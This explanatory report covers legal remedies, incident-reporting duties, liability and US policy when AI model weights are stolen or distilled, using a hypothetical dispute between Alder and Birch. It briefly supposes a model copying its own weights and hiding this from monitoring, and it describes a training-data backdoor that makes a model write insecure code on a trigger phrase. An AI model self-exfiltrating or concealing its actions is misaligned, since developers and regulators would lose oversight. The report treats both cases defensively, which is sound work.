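If Alder wins in the United States, it can recover its losses and any further profit Birch made from the weights, or else a reasonable royalty. If Birch acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award extra damages of up to twice that amount. It can also forbid Birch from using the weights, sometimes only for as long as honest development would have taken.

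The judge can also order Birch to take active steps to protect the secret, which could include deleting the model. In a 2021 consumer-protection settlement, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. The settlement shows that deletion is a workable remedy, but it was over misleading customers, so it doesn't show that Alder would be entitled to deletion.

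A deletion order would have to cover every model derived from Alder's weights, because an order to delete one file would be nearly useless. Distilled models are a harder case. If Alder's answers made up 2 per cent of the training data for a later Birch model, a judge might consider deletion excessive and award a royalty. Birch could also secretly keep a copy, as Ding did, so the court could appoint an expert to run descent tests on Birch's future models. If Birch has already published the weights, other people will still have them.

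Enforcement is harder if Birch is abroad. The Defend Trade Secrets Act can apply to conduct in other countries if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the theft. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court let Motorola claim Hytera's profits from foreign sales on this basis. Collecting the money from a company in China can be difficult, because no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce an American judgment.

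Criminal charges may achieve even less against a foreign company. US prosecutors accused China's Pangang Group of conspiring to steal DuPont's method of making a white pigment. Reuters' *9th Circ. affirms Chinese cos. must face criminal DuPont trade secret case* reported that an appeals court rejected Pangang's claim to immunity in 2021. But the government permanently dropped the case in July 2026, after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Prosecutors were able to arrest Walter Liew, a businessman in California, and he received a 15-year sentence in 2014.

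Alder could instead sue in Birch's own country. China IP Law Update describes a case in which a New Zealand diagnostics company won 1.8 million yuan in China from a former employee and his firm, which had used the company's production secrets. The Supreme People's Court chose that case to show that China treats foreign owners equally, so it isn't evidence of how often they win.

Governments can also act without a trial. On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors had alleged in 2024 that Ding signed 7 per cent of Zhisuan over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. MiraclePlus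 might mean that the affiliate made the deal or that no money changed hands, but the sanctions took effect without a court deciding whether MiraclePlus had invested.

Customs officers can't do much about a downloaded model. The US International Trade Commission can block imports made with stolen secrets, but in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) an appeals court held that this power covers physical goods, not files sent electronically. Alder may have more success with the American companies that Birch relies on. A federal injunction also binds people who have notice of it and actively help the defendant break it. An American cloud host or model-sharing site that received a copy of the injunction would have good reason to stop serving the model, even if Birch ignored the order.

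## Reporting duties and responsibility after a loss

Reporting rules may give Alder only days to tell a government that its weights are gone, though Alder can take months to decide whether to sue Birch. The American rules cover few thefts, because they apply only to the largest models and only after somebody has died or been injured.

### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴, a hundredth of the threshold, by the common rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

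The EU's AI Act covers smaller models too. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer of such a model must report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the deadlines. Developers may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to the site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

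| | California | New York | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a theft of weights count before it injures anyone? | No | No | Yes under the code, doubtful under the Act |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |
| Usual deadline for a theft | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after confirming it or having good reason to believe it | 5 days after learning of it |
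| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The two American definitions are almost identical. They cover unauthorised access to the weights, changes to them and their removal, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Neither mentions accidental publication, though a stranger downloading the weights might count as unauthorised access.

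New York's legislature originally went further. According to National Law Review, the version the governor signed in December 2025 covered theft, accidental release and unauthorised access if there was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

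The text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* imposes fines only on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's law has the same limit, but smaller frontier developers still have to report. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, instead lists New York's fines among the rules for all frontier developers.

Companies that only host or use other developers' models have no duty to report under either state's law. If a thief takes Alder's weights from a rented server, Alder may therefore depend on its contract with the host for prompt notice. Notion waited nine days to hear from Fireworks, which is longer than the EU code gives a developer to report a theft it knows about.

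### One theft under all three rules

Suppose Alder has grown into a large developer and finishes training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. On 1 March 2027, before anyone has put the model to use, Alder discovers that an intruder has copied the weights. Nobody has been harmed.

Alder doesn't have to report this to California or New York. Both states require a report within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But on a literal reading, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only once it has injured someone, so even a thief's threat to attack a hospital wouldn't trigger the requirement.

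The answer might change if the model had copied its own weights and hidden this from Alder's monitoring. Both states count such deception as a critical safety incident if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured.

Both laws cover a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ calculations, but they define a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than that number. A checkpoint stolen at 9 × 10²⁵ calculations might not qualify, even though a thief could finish training it.

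If Alder follows the EU code, it has to send its first report by 6 March. The code counts unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as exfiltration, even if the intruder never moved the file. The first report covers the dates, the chain of events and Alder's response, but the root cause analysis can come later. Alder then has to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

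It is less clear that the Act itself requires any of this. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and its definitions take priority over the code's. A recital to the Act also indicates that the duties start when a model goes on the market, whereas the code covers a model's whole life cycle. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. Alder would be wise to report anyway, because an unnecessary report has little downside.

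Suppose somebody uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. At noon on 5 May, a test suggests that the attacker's model descends from Alder's. If that gives Alder a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, its New York deadline is noon on 8 May, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The EU code allows ten days after Alder learns that its model was involved in a death, so that deadline is 15 May. California's deadline is 20 May if 5 May counts as the day of discovery.

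The strength of the match therefore affects when Alder has to report. A strong match between the weights would probably be enough to require a report in New York, but a weak similarity between answers might not be. Alder might also argue that the attacker's decision caused the death and that the theft did not "result in" it, but it would be risky to stay silent on that basis.

Even the harmless theft in March could cost Alder money. Both states require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. If the intruder got in because Alder had ignored its own framework, the state's attorney general could seek a fine.

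California also protects employees who report such a failure. Its whistleblower rules define a critical safety incident more widely, including thefts of model weights that damage property. This wider definition helps determine which employees the rules protect, but it doesn't change what Alder must report. A protected employee can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that Alder broke the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

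California and New York keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymised summaries, so a company that had unknowingly bought the stolen copy wouldn't learn about the theft from either state. But a report would give Alder a dated outside record of the loss that it could use in a later dispute.

Both state laws could also lose force. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards these two as prime targets.

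### Who answers for the harm

The reporting laws do little to settle who should compensate the patient's family. New York's law gives the family no right to sue over a violation, and it lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible. Both states leave existing legal remedies in place, so the family would rely mainly on negligence and product liability law.

The attacker's responsibility is the clearest, since people are liable for harm they cause on purpose. If the thief only sold the copy, their liability for the attack would depend more on what they could have foreseen. Either person may be abroad, unidentified or unable to pay, which gives the family a reason to sue Alder.

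To win a negligence claim, the family would have to prove that Alder owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the death. American courts often hesitate to hold one person responsible for a stranger's crime. Their decisions about stolen vehicles show how the argument might go:

- In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a federal appeals court in Washington held a truck's owner liable after a thief ran somebody over. The driver had left the key in the truck, which broke a local traffic rule.
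- In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's Supreme Court reached the opposite result for an ordinary car with its key in the ignition.
- A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court held the owners of a bulldozer liable after intruders started it and couldn't stop it. The owners had left it unlocked, and a runaway bulldozer was unusually dangerous.

A powerful model is more like the bulldozer than the car, particularly if its developer has published a warning about what it could do in the wrong hands. But this is an argument by analogy, and courts have not settled the question for AI models. Alder would also have a good defence if the thief was a leading state hacking group that reasonable precautions wouldn't have stopped.

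The host that stored the weights would face a similar argument, though it is one step further from the patient. Alder's claim against the host is simpler because the two have a contract, but hosting contracts commonly limit how much the host has to pay. If the intruder came through the host's supplier, Alder may have no contract with that supplier.

Suppose Birch didn't know the model was stolen when it bought its copy and built a medical advice service on it. The service then recommends the wrong dose, and a patient is injured. Birch's good faith may protect it from a trade-secret claim until Alder warns it of the theft, but it doesn't excuse Birch from testing a service that it sells to patients.

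In the EU, Birch's position will be worse for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A revised product liability directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries from defects, even without proof that it was careless. Birch would normally count as the manufacturer if it sold the service under its own name. Alder would have a defence if it had never put the stolen model on the market. In the United States, the extent to which strict product liability applies to software is still unsettled.

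A custody record can move responsibility in any direction:

| What the records show | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Alder delivered the weights intact, and the host ignored an alarm about the intruder | Strengthens the case against the host |
| Alder let a former contractor keep a working access key | Strengthens the case against Alder |
| Birch bought an unsigned file from an anonymous seller and asked no questions | Suggests that Birch was careless |
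| The seller gave Birch a convincing forged history, and Birch checked it | Helps Birch answer a claim of carelessness, and strengthens the case against the seller |

Many American states let a jury divide the blame. Suppose a jury puts the patient's loss at $1 million and assigns 50 per cent of the blame to the thief, 30 per cent to Alder and 20 per cent to Birch. If the thief has disappeared and each company pays only its own share, the patient receives $500,000. Where defendants are jointly liable, Alder or Birch may have to pay the full $1 million. States differ on this, so a log that reduces a company's share of the blame by 10 percentage points could save it $100,000 in one state and much more or less in another.

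### Following a flaw from model to model

Provenance records are also useful when nobody has stolen anything. Suppose a researcher finds that one of Alder's open models writes insecure code whenever a question contains a certain phrase. Somebody had added poisoned examples to the training data. According to Alder's training log, the model was first trained on them on 9 March, so models built from earlier checkpoints shouldn't have this flaw unless their makers used the same data.

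To warn the others, Alder could proceed as follows:

1. Search public bills of materials for the hash of any affected checkpoint.
2. Repeat the search for each derived model it finds, since other people may have built on that model in turn.
3. Run descent tests on likely models that have no records.
4. Test every candidate for the flaw itself, because later training may have removed it.

If ten companies built directly on the flawed model and each of their models had six descendants, Alder would have 70 models to check. It might miss models that picked up the flaw through distillation.

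Alder can issue a safety warning on weaker evidence than it would need for an accusation. More than half the matches in the earlier search of 1,000 public models were wrong, which would be a poor basis for lawsuits. But a wrong match in a safety warning leads only to an unnecessary check, and missing a descendant is worse. Alder should therefore set a lower threshold for warnings.

Under the EU code, developers should make it easier for companies that modify their models to report incidents to the original developer or to the authorities. Developers also need to warn those companies, and Alder can do so directly only if it knows who has built on its model.

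Deployers have their own reasons to find out what they are running. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, acknowledged that its latest product was based on an open-source model, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. This is normally legitimate, but customers who don't know which model a product is built on can't tell whether a warning about that model applies to the product.

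A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), dated 20 November, found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in these models' behavior and security. The committee chairmen want an American alternative to Chinese models, so they have a political interest in the warning. But whatever country a model comes from, a buyer who can't test for every flaw can at least look up known problems with the models it was derived from.

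If the product runs on Birch's servers, the customer can't check the files, so it would have to test the product's answers or insist on a contract that requires Birch to name the original model and report any change. A customer that holds the weights can use hashes or descent tests instead.

### NSTM-4 and later measures

Theft-reporting rules don't readily apply to distillation, which the US government addressed separately. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios's office at the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

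Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial* (2026) summarises the memorandum's four promises. The government would share information with American AI companies about the methods and organisations involved, help the companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these promises imposed a penalty by itself.

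Kratsios acknowledged in the memorandum that distilled models don't fully reproduce the originals. He predicted that better detection would leave companies that rely on distillation with "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the promises reasonable but too weak. He compared them to measures that had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft, and criticised the memorandum for leaving out export controls on chips, which he considered the government's most effective tool. He suggested that Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, due about two weeks later, might explain the omission. The State Department did send Beijing a formal complaint. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

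The strongest proposal for penalties came from Congress. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*) won unanimous support in the House Foreign Affairs Committee the day before Kratsios's office issued the memorandum. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organisations that extract American models' abilities and the networks that supply them with false accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

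Just Security defends this discretion because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped distilling. It also argues that official findings would improve a public debate that has relied on accusations from the affected companies. Any improvement depends on how much evidence the government publishes, since sanctions decisions often rest on classified files.

Uncertainty about competition law also limits how much of their own evidence the companies can pool, though they have begun sharing some information. An employee of the Law Reform Institute wrote the article, and the institute has asked federal regulators to confirm that narrow exchanges about distillation are lawful. Such exchanges would help catch a distiller that spreads its questions across several providers, because no single provider sees the whole campaign.

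The June export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable also covered Mythos. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. The same article describes a gap in nationality-based controls that let OpenAI and Google supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent without breaking export rules. In June, OpenAI suspended API users with links to Alibaba because it suspected distillation.

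In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and announced an investigation into Chinese intellectual property theft. The intelligence agencies issued their advisory against six Chinese companies in September. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. The sanctions on Zhisuan four days later concerned Ding's theft of documents from Google. In November, VOA reported that American curbs on overseas computing could delay leading Chinese models, but those curbs restrict computing power rather than distillation.

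On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass the bill, which had apparently still not become law. Five days later, the joint congressional report again recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction.

Sanctions could also affect companies that have not distilled any models. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's assets would raise difficult questions for American firms that had built products on its open models. Those firms would first have to identify which of their products derive from that developer's models, and a firm without records might need the tests that Alder used on Birch.
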